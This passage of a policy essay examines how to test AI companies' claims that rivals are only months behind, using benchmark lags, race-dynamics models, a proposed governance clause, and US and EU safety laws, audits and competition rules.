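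A model may also do badly on a test because its developer chose to weaken it. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Tests of the released model would therefore understate what Moonshot could build for itself or for the Chinese government.

### Computing power, release dates and intelligence

A rival's chips are easier to count than its ideas, which is why Sutskever counted Google's in 2017. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in a single year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Such spending helps a company run experiments, train larger models and serve more customers, so it is decent evidence of who can keep competing but poor evidence of who is ahead today. By Epoch AI's estimates, one of them speculative, xAI used about 86 times as much computing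 power to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. The two models scored about the same, though Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later and Moonshot could use newer methods.

Release dates are public, but they reflect decisions about when to sell, so they can make a rival look closer or further behind than it is. Kimi K3 came out seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights became public. OpenAI released its first chatbot months before Anthropic did, but Anthropic had been holding its own back.

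Unreleased models affect both sides of a comparison. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. If American companies test their models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger than the gap between releases. For example, if an American company tests for three months before release and a Chinese one for one month, a three-month lag between their releases is a five-month lag between their laboratories. If a rival is keeping a strong model secret, the true gap is smaller than the gap between releases.

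A rival may also have a system without being able to use it widely. A government that wants a model to plan one operation needs only a few copies, but a company that wants AI to do its research may need hundreds of thousands, so the number of chips it has matters. A lower price per run can help a follower. A full run of the network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $85 would buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's weaker model. The extra attempts help only on tasks the weaker model can sometimes complete.

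Intelligence agencies might fill some of the gaps left by public evidence. They settled the question of the missile gap with photographs, but satellites can show only the size of a data centre, its power supply and roughly when it opened, not what its computers are training. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad would not appear at the developer's own site. Spies or intercepted messages could reveal an unreleased model, but outsiders can't inspect such evidence and would have to trust a leader who cites it. The procedure still works if someone with access to the evidence writes down the forecast and its reasons, because the outcome will usually become public even if the evidence doesn't.

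### Copying from the leader

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that anyone considering a slowdown should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, spying, the use of American models in their work, and *distillation*, which means training a model on a competitor's answers. Distillation makes the follower's progress depend partly on the leader's.

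Whether a rival relies on copying the leader can change the leader's decision. Suppose the rival is three months behind and half of its speed comes from copying. If the leader stops releasing better models, the rival may need about six months to catch up, so the measured lag of three months would understate how long the leader could wait. If the rival does not copy at all, three months is the right figure.

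How much Chinese progress comes from distillation is disputed. Moonshot attributed K3's gains to its own technical innovations, and 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying. This counts against the view that Chinese progress is all distillation, but Moonshot could have used answers it had gathered earlier. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on hacking than on other tests. American companies block most requests for attack code, so a rival would have little to copy. The lower score could equally reflect different training priorities.

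### The gap in December 2026

Suppose an American developer is deciding in December 2026 whether to skip safeguards that would take three months to finish. Its chief executive argues that China is only about three months behind. A testable version of this claim is that a Chinese model available to the public will score at least 368 on the Progress Index by 31 March 2027. That was the score of the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 3 December. A Chinese model is likely to reach it by the deadline if the lag is three months, and unlikely to if the lag is eight.

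The executive's evidence would be the public scores and perhaps some private intelligence. The next table lists the best current measurements. Besides the measurements described above, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the lag on hacking for GLM-5.3, a model by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

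| Measure | Lag | Lead left after a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out (Raschka) | 2 months | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December (Raschka) | 3 months | About none |
| Average for open-weight models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 1 month |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | 1.4 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | 1 to 4 months |
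| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Average for Chinese models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | 4 months (range 1 to 11) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 months | 5 months |

The right-hand column assumes that the rival continues at its current pace. In the first two rows, the executive is right that waiting would use up the lead, but in the others the company could finish the safeguards and still be ahead. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would fit within every lag in the table, while a six-month pause would fit only within the longer ones.

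Open-weight models and Chinese models also overlap only partly. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba keeps some of its strong models closed. The table is irrelevant if the executive is really worried about OpenAI or Google, which may be only weeks away.

Which row matters depends on the fear. If the fear is that criminals will download a model and use it to attack hospitals, the hacking figures are the best guide, and a safeguard on the American model gives about four to seven months of protection. If the fear is that China will overtake the United States in general ability, the first and last rows are the most relevant, and they differ by six months. CAISI's figure is old, and Moonshot has since released two stronger models. Raschka's figure is new but uses tests that developers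 can prepare for. In the earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was about four months longer on private tests. If that still holds, the gap in December 2026 is closer to seven months than to three, though this is a rough guess.

The inequality in the first section uses *p*, the rival's chance of finishing first. Converting a lag into *p* requires knowing how uncertain the finishing dates are. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer's date independently follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. The difference between the two dates then has a standard deviation of about 8.5 months. A rival three months behind would finish first 36% of the time, one four months behind 32%, and one eight months behind 17%.

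With the first section's invented risks, dropping the commitment could never be worthwhile if the rival's chance started below one in three. Keeping it would therefore be the better choice if the rival were four months or more behind. Even if the rival were three months behind, dropping the commitment would lower the total risk only if it cut the rival's chance from 36% to about 4%. Gaining three months would double the lead to six months, but the rival would still have a 24% chance.

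The company also has less drastic remedies, none of which requires it to break a promise. It could detect and block accounts that copy its model's answers, which would slow a rival that depends on them. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out this copying, known as distillation, because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix. The company could also build the safeguards while it trains the model, or move chips from other products, as OpenAI moved staff during its code red in 2025. If the executive still wants to break the promise, the company should record which of these remedies it considered and why it rejected them.

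### Can knowing the gap make a race more dangerous?

An accurate measurement could still do harm if it led rivals to take more risks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this in *Racing to the Precipice* (*AI & Society*, 2016). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's *s*. When μ is large, capability matters more to winning than reducing safety does.

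Take two teams that each regard a win by the other as being as bad as a disaster. Their best choices depend on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose *s* = μ/2.
- If each knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses *s* = *c*/2.
- If both know everything, the leader chooses *s* equal to its lead. With any more caution, the other team could overtake it by dropping its own safeguards.

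In every case *s* stops at 1. Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when taking less care over safety would change who wins. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger tends to increase with more information, more teams and more hostility between them. With five teams and μ = 1, the risk is at least 80% whatever the teams know.

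But AI companies know their own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two rows. Knowing the rival's capability as well can raise or lower the risk. For example, if each team sees a win by the other as halfway between its own success and a disaster, with μ = 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both.

The risk also varies widely around these averages, depending on how close the rival is. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, a leader with a capability of 1.0 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. If it learns that the other team's capability is 0.2, its lead is 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. If it learns that the other team's capability is 0.9, its lead is 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

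Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager focused on these two effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*). Like Armstrong and colleagues, they compared unknown, private and public information, and assumed that a disaster would hurt everyone and that safety work slows a team down. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model the best performer always wins, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues varied how *decisive* the race was, meaning how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. They found that public information was less dangerous than private information except when the race was highly decisive. In a less decisive race, rivals who learn they are close have less reason to take risks for a small lead, while those who learn they are far apart can still slow down.

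Competition between chatbots has not looked very decisive so far, but it could become decisive if AI began to speed up its own development. The argument for keeping the gaps between competitors secret and the argument that a small lead is worth a large risk both depend on competition becoming decisive, which is still uncertain.

Both models also assume that teams interpret their information correctly, but the Americans who believed in the missile gap misinterpreted theirs. Accurate public figures would have corrected them. Neither model includes this benefit of publishing information, or the possibility that a speaker gains from exaggerating.

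### Publish the gap or show it to a checker?

Evaluators should publish the gaps between *released* models. Anyone with some money can already run these tests, so keeping the results secret would mainly leave the public and legislators less informed than the companies. Evaluators should publish several measures with their margins of error, including results on private tests, so that nobody can present the shortest lag as the only one.

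For unreleased models, a trusted checker should see the evidence before the public does. Publishing exact scores and training dates would show competitors how close they are, and might reveal which methods work. The checker would receive the dated forecast and the evidence, compare them with what it can learn about the rival, and publish only whether the evidence supports the claim. It could release the rest after a year or two, when the models are obsolete.

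Even this short answer reveals some information. But a leader who publicly calls a rival close has already spread the dangerous message, whether or not it is true. If the checker agrees, the rival learns little that is new, although it may believe a checker more readily than a competitor. Everyone has less reason to cut corners if the checker disagrees. Claims that a company uses only in private are harder to handle, because announcing a close race that nobody had mentioned could start one. The checker should report on those to the people making the decision rather than publicly.

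Publishing only the large gaps would not avoid that problem, because competitors would soon learn that an unpublished result meant a small gap. The checker would have to set its rules on what to publish before it knew the results.

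## What could hold urgency claims to the evidence

A reviewer can test a claim about a rival only if the organisation making the claim has to hand over its evidence. Most of the leaders in earlier sections had no such duty, though their organisations could have imposed one on themselves. Several governments now require AI companies to explain changes to their safety policies, but a company can give a reason without proving it.

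### Rules a company can write for itself

The simplest rule is for the company to write down, before any rival is close, which capability would justify changing its safety commitments, who would have to reach it and how it would be measured. This gives the company a way to test the first premise of the urgency argument, that a rival is close, and stops leaders from choosing a measure after they have seen the results. OpenAI's Charter included a trigger of this kind in its promise to stop competing with a careful rival, but it didn't name anyone to judge whether a rival had met it.

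Medicine offers some evidence that choosing the measure of success before a study begins changes its conclusions. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall.

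A company also needs a standard of proof, which should rise with the danger of the change. The first section's inequality gives a minimum. Even if dropping the commitment took the rival out of the race altogether, it would lower the total risk only if the rival's original chance of finishing first, *p*, were higher than

(*D* − *K*) / (*R* − *K*).

With the invented risks in that section (20% if the rival is first, 5% if we are first with the commitment and 10% if we are first without it), the minimum is 5/15, or one in three. If dropping the commitment raised our own risk only from 5% to 6%, the minimum would be 1/15, or about 7%. Calculating the minimum requires estimates of all three risks, so anyone applying the rule has to check whether the rival would do more harm and whether the gain exceeds the loss. Anthropic published no such estimates when it dropped its promise to pause.

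People with no financial stake should decide whether a company can drop a safety commitment. They can question every premise, including whether keeping the commitment would lose the company its lead and whether the proposed change would close the gap. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but staff and investors who could leave forced it to reinstate him. A panel that rules only on a single safeguard or launch gives staff and investors less reason to revolt.

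The panel should exist before anyone makes an urgency claim. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability and concluded that people think most self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed to an opinion mostly look for arguments that support it.

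Exceptions should expire, because evidence about rivals soon goes out of date. Renewing them should require new evidence as well as another vote, because an expiry date does little by itself. Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to lapse at the end of 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

Finally, the company should publish its evidence so that outsiders can test all five premises. Visibility probably helped keep the genome laboratories to their promise.

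A company can repeal any of its own rules. It can make this harder by putting a rule in its certificate of incorporation, which a Delaware company generally can't amend without a shareholder vote, or in a contract with a funder. A funder with no commercial interest would probably protect the rule better than shareholders, who may also want to drop it. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, as funders, held the genome project to its commitments.

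### A model clause

A clause that combines these rules could read:

1. *Scope.* This clause applies whenever the company weakens or removes a safety commitment and a competitor's progress is among the reasons, whether or not the company says so in public.
2. *Evidence.* Management submits a dated forecast that names the competitor, the capability and the probability. It also estimates the total risk with and without the change, how many weeks the change would save, and what cheaper measures could achieve.
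3. *Standard.* The company may make the change only if it would lower the total risk, and would still do so if the competitor's chances of finishing first were a quarter lower than management believes.
4. *Decision.* A standing panel decides by majority. Its members hold no shares in the company, and their pay does not depend on its results. If the company could not reverse the change, the panel must be unanimous.
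5. *Expiry.* Permission for a reversible change ends after 90 days unless the panel renews it on new evidence.
6. *Publication.* Within seven days the company publishes the forecast, the panel's reasons and any dissent. An outside checker sees whatever must stay secret, and can delay publication if it would reveal a close race that nobody has made public.
7. *Emergency.* If waiting for the panel would probably cause serious harm, the chief executive may make a reversible change for up to 14 days, but only once on the same evidence.

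The margin in the third rule is a matter of judgement. In the first section's example, dropping the commitment cut the total risk from 17% to 14%. If the rival's chances were a quarter lower, at 60% with the commitment and 30% without it, dropping it would cut the risk from 14% to 13%, so the change would still pass. If the chances were half the original estimates, the risk would rise from 11% to 12%, and the change would fail. A margin of a quarter is generous to management, given that American analysts once overestimated Soviet missile numbers by a factor of 35 or more.

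### OpenAI's 2019 decision under the clause

OpenAI named no rival when it announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, so a clause that covered only public urgency claims would not have applied to the decision. A clause that also covered private ones would have applied, because the founders' emails show that Google's progress was one of their main reasons for it.

The application would have been weak on evidence. The founders could name a rival but had no dated forecast of when it would build AGI. The released emails contain only one estimate of the probability that DeepMind would succeed, Musk's remark three years earlier that it was likely to exceed 10%. Nobody had estimated how much the new structure would add to the danger from OpenAI's own work, or how many months it would save. The founders would have done better on alternatives, since they had considered donations, a merger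 with Tesla and a cryptocurrency, and had good reasons to expect enormous computing costs.

Brockman could not have sat on the panel, because he expected to own shares. Selling investors a claim on future profits is hard to reverse, so the panel would have had to be unanimous. It would probably have told the founders to come back with figures, as OpenAI had enough money for about two years. It might also have asked whether investors needed returns of up to 100 times their money. Four months later, Microsoft accepted a cap of 20 times, though earlier investors could argue that they had taken a bigger risk.

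A refusal would have hurt OpenAI. It trained GPT-3 after Microsoft invested, and with a year's delay it might have lost the lead that model gave it and some of its researchers. The clause doesn't determine whether such a loss matters to the mission, but it would have required the founders to argue the point before a panel of people who did not stand to get rich from the answer.

### State laws on safety frameworks

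California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define a material modification. The law also does not specify what a justification must contain, so a claim that competitors are close would probably be enough. The company can write the justification after making the change, when its leaders are likely to defend the decision rather than examine it.

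The same section bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its own models or about how it manages that risk. A claim that a rival is six months behind is not obviously a statement about either subject. California's attorney general could argue that it becomes a statement about managing risk when a company uses it to justify weaker safeguards. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and leaders who sincerely believed the claim on poor evidence would rely on that exemption.

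Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company like OpenAI, which might worry more about a public lawsuit.

A developer that breaks its own framework also faces this penalty, so a promise in the framework is binding while it lasts. This improves on a purely voluntary promise, but it gives companies a reason to write broad exceptions, because a company that lowers its safeguards under a competitor clause is still following its framework.

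The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is also narrow. It concerns catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon, acting criminally without human oversight or evading control. The law would not have covered Google's pledge on weapons or OpenAI's profit caps.

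New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same words as California's law on justifications, misleading statements and good faith (New York Legislature, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). Its penalty for repeated violations is higher, at up to $3 million (New York Legislature, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. An earlier draft of the Californian bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

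Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material deviation from the act's requirements and explain "its rationale". If a company missed a requirement because it feared a rival, the auditor would have to record that reason.

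The audit covers the act's whole section on safety frameworks, including its ban on misleading statements about managing risk, so a determined auditor could ask what evidence lay behind a justification that cited competitors. But the auditor would not be expressly required to find out whether the fear of competitors was well founded, and a less determined one could just note that the company had published its justification.

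Whether an auditor reports honestly may depend on who chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the result, but it lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Judging a company's evidence about a rival also takes more discretion than measuring pollution.

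### The EU code of practice

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires a company to log how and why it has changed its framework. The company must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it.

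The code comes closer than the American laws to requiring a forecast. A company must estimate when its models will reach the next level of danger, and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Before it sells a model, it must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold. Both rules resemble steps in the procedure for checking urgency claims, but they concern the company's own models. It would be easy to draft versions that also cover any competitor the company cites.

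The code allows a company to go ahead only if the risk from its model is acceptable, and that rule makes no exception for a rival's progress. But each company proposes its own test of acceptable risk, and it could try to make that test depend on what competitors do. The code already has one rule that depends on competitors' models. A company need not follow the code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can check that condition, but they usually can't check a belief about a rival's unreleased model.

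Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, examine their models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It may lack the staff to use these powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in its AI safety unit. Gao also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

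| Law or code | Duty to explain a weaker framework | Who can check | Duty to test a claim about a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Within 30 days | Attorney general | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Within 30 days | Attorney general | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | Within 30 days | Annual auditor and attorney general | None stated, but an auditor could ask for the evidence |
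| EU code of practice | In a log that the AI Office sees | AI Office | None stated, but the office can demand documents |

All four require a company to state a reason, but none expressly requires anyone to check whether a claim about a rival is true. A short amendment could change that by requiring a company whose justification relies on a claim about a competitor to attach a dated forecast and send the unredacted evidence to the regulator or auditor. New York might be able to do this without a new law, if the rulemaking power in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* extends to what a justification must contain.

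### Misleading consumers and investors

American advertising law has a stricter standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company would need evidence before advertising its model as six months ahead of a competitor's, but not before telling its staff or a senator that the competitor was six months behind, because the rule protects customers deciding what to buy. Competitors can sue over false advertising about their products, but not normally over what a company says to lawmakers.

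Securities law covers more of what leaders say, because investors care about competition. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in share-sale documents can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. Suppose a company wrote in such a document that it believed a rival would overtake it within months, but did not mention that its own analysts disagreed. Investors might have a case if the omission mattered to them and made the statement misleading. Anthropic became subject to these rules when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

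Securities law discourages executives from understating how close a rival is much more than from exaggerating it. Investors usually sue when a company has hidden a threat and its share price falls. A company that exaggerates its rivals seldom loses its shareholders money in this way, and lawyers encourage companies to list competition among their risks.

Ordinary negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care, and following industry practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of the industry had not adopted them. A court could similarly reject an AI company's argument that competition left it no time for tests. But somebody must first suffer harm and sue, so negligence law mainly works through companies' fear of paying damages.

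### Embedded evaluators and Amodei's principles

Embedded evaluators can observe a dispute over safeguards as it happens. They could find out how long a safety test would really take, whether managers considered moving chips from another product, and what the company's staff thought of a rival. These findings would test the third and fourth premises. An evaluator inside one company can't see how close another is, but one with access to several could compare them without telling any of them what it saw. Such an evaluator would need strict rules against passing on secrets.

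There is little evidence yet on how well this works. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In its reviews that autumn, METR reached independent conclusions about Anthropic's models and research, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from one review. The company can also end evaluators' access under a voluntary arrangement.

Amodei wants Congress to make the access compulsory. It is one of five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

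1. Companies assess the risk each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.
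4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, for example by making companies wait before they use a much stronger model to build the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three would give outsiders much better evidence about the danger of a company's own work, the *K* and *D* of the inequality. As Stanton describes them, none of the five requires a company to prove what it says about a rival. The last two would make such claims matter less, because American competitors would have to slow down too. Amodei argues that self-regulation can't achieve this, because a single company that didn't comply could endanger everyone.

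An American law can't directly slow China down, so Amodei proposes combining regulation with controls on chip exports, blocks on Chinese access to data centres abroad, better security, and action against distillation. These measures could protect a lead without loosening a safeguard, and the fourth premise tends to obscure such options. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

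Amodei also opposes any federal law that would stop states from going further, and says complying with regulation should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz supports both positions. Karpf, who objects to letting Amodei set the pace, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and expects regulation to change what companies find profitable.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that they would try to regulate AI but that the administration would veto whatever they passed.

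Charity regulators already have some power to block a change in advance, and they used it to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control. They could make an organisation prove that it had no other way to raise money. But their power over a company depends on charitable assets or a charity's control, so they have no similar power over Google or Meta.

### Employees who speak out or leave

Employees often know before outsiders do that a claim about a rival is weak, just as OpenAI's staff knew first that its safety team was not getting the promised computing power.

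California protects certain employees who report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. They can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported a problem and quarterly summaries for officers and directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's act has no whistleblower rules. The EU has opened a confidential reporting channel.

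These protections fit urgency claims poorly. Illinois protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An analyst who tracks competitors' models may not be one of them, and a report that "our chief executive has exaggerated how close Google is" describes neither a catastrophe nor a clear violation. The model clause would help, because a company that adopted it as part of its legal framework would break the law if it hid its analysts' forecasts from the panel. A safety employee who reported the concealment would have a much stronger claim to protection.

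Some employees resign instead. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies.

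A resignation can draw attention to a claim, but it helps others check the claim only if the person who leaves can disclose facts. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues at Los Alamos why he was leaving, and the work went on without him. Threats to resign have more force when many people make them together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to bring Altman back.

Bengio's advice could therefore work if enough people followed it, because researchers are scarce and the companies need them. If only the most worried employees leave, fewer of those who remain will be likely to challenge an urgency claim. Before resigning, an employee could ask management for the dated forecast and evidence behind its claim, and make a protected report if the law allows it. If management refused to show any evidence, that would be a more informative reason to leave than general unease.

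### Agreements among rivals

If competitors all keep the same commitment, none of them loses its lead by keeping it. Suppose that in the first section's example the rival agrees to safeguards that cut the risk from its winning from 20% to 10%. If we keep our own commitment, the total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%. If the agreement collapses and we drop our commitment, it is 14%, as before. But it is hard to trust the other side. The physicists' secrecy arrangement of 1939 ended when one group published, while biologists kept to their pause of 1974 with no known violations. The biologists were asking for a short delay, and a conference was already planned to decide what would follow.

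Competition law limits what companies can agree to. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. Companies can't easily justify such agreements on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

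Courts and regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors discuss safety together. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. AI companies that met to discuss safety could likewise agree to do little about it.

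| What competitors agree to do | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Lobby together for a law that limits all of them | Generally protected since the Supreme Court's *Noerr* decision of 1961 |
| Share information about attacks and safety failures | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Write safety tests through an open standards body | Usually lawful, but courts weigh the benefits against any harm to competition |
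| Delay training or releases by private agreement | Risky, because a court may see an agreement to limit output |
| Delay because a law requires it | Lawful, since they need no agreement with each other |

Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. US officials used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. It is doubtful that the Act could cover an agreement to develop something more slowly, so the waiver Amodei wants would probably need a new law. That law could require outside verification in exchange and limit the waiver to specific safety measures, so that companies could not use it to protect their profits.

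Nothing in competition law stops one company from slowing down alone, as Anthropic did in November.

### When the commitment is a mistake

Binding rules can also hold a careful developer to a bad decision. In early 1977 NIH kept scientists from using a plasmid that later proved to be among the safest available. Anthropic's old policy could have required security that RAND thought no company could yet achieve. A strict standard of proof also favours a rival that works in secret, because it leaves little evidence.

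The German bomb is a useful test of whether the model clause would leave room for a real emergency. In October 1941 nobody on the Allied side could have shown that Germany was likely to succeed first, but a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been so terrible that a modest chance of one was enough to justify a sprint. If the risk from such a monopoly was 50%, and sprinting raised the risk from the Allies' own bomb from 5% to 10%, sprinting would be justified if Germany had at least a 5/45, or about 11%, chance of succeeding first. These figures are invented too, but they show how the required chance falls as the harm from a rival's victory grows. A panel could have approved the sprint. Under the 90-day rule, it would have reviewed the claim again soon after the Alsos mission read the Strasbourg papers in late 1944, when the German threat could no longer justify an extension.

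The emergency rule in the clause is open to abuse, since leaders under pressure tend to see emergencies. It therefore permits only reversible changes and does not let the chief executive use the same evidence twice. For example, it would let a company switch off a faulty filter that was blocking hospitals during a cyberattack, but not release a model's weights.

Laws that require only a justification or an audit give a company the most flexibility but do the least to stop a bad decision, because the company can act first and explain later. A government power to block models would be less flexible, though how much less would depend largely on how quickly officials could hear an appeal. Fixed waiting periods are the most rigid. If a hostile state really were weeks from a decisive lead, a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days could be disastrous. Congress could let an agency shorten the wait if it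 had the same kind of evidence that the model clause requires. The agency could also check the company's claim against secret intelligence, which a company's own panel would rarely see.
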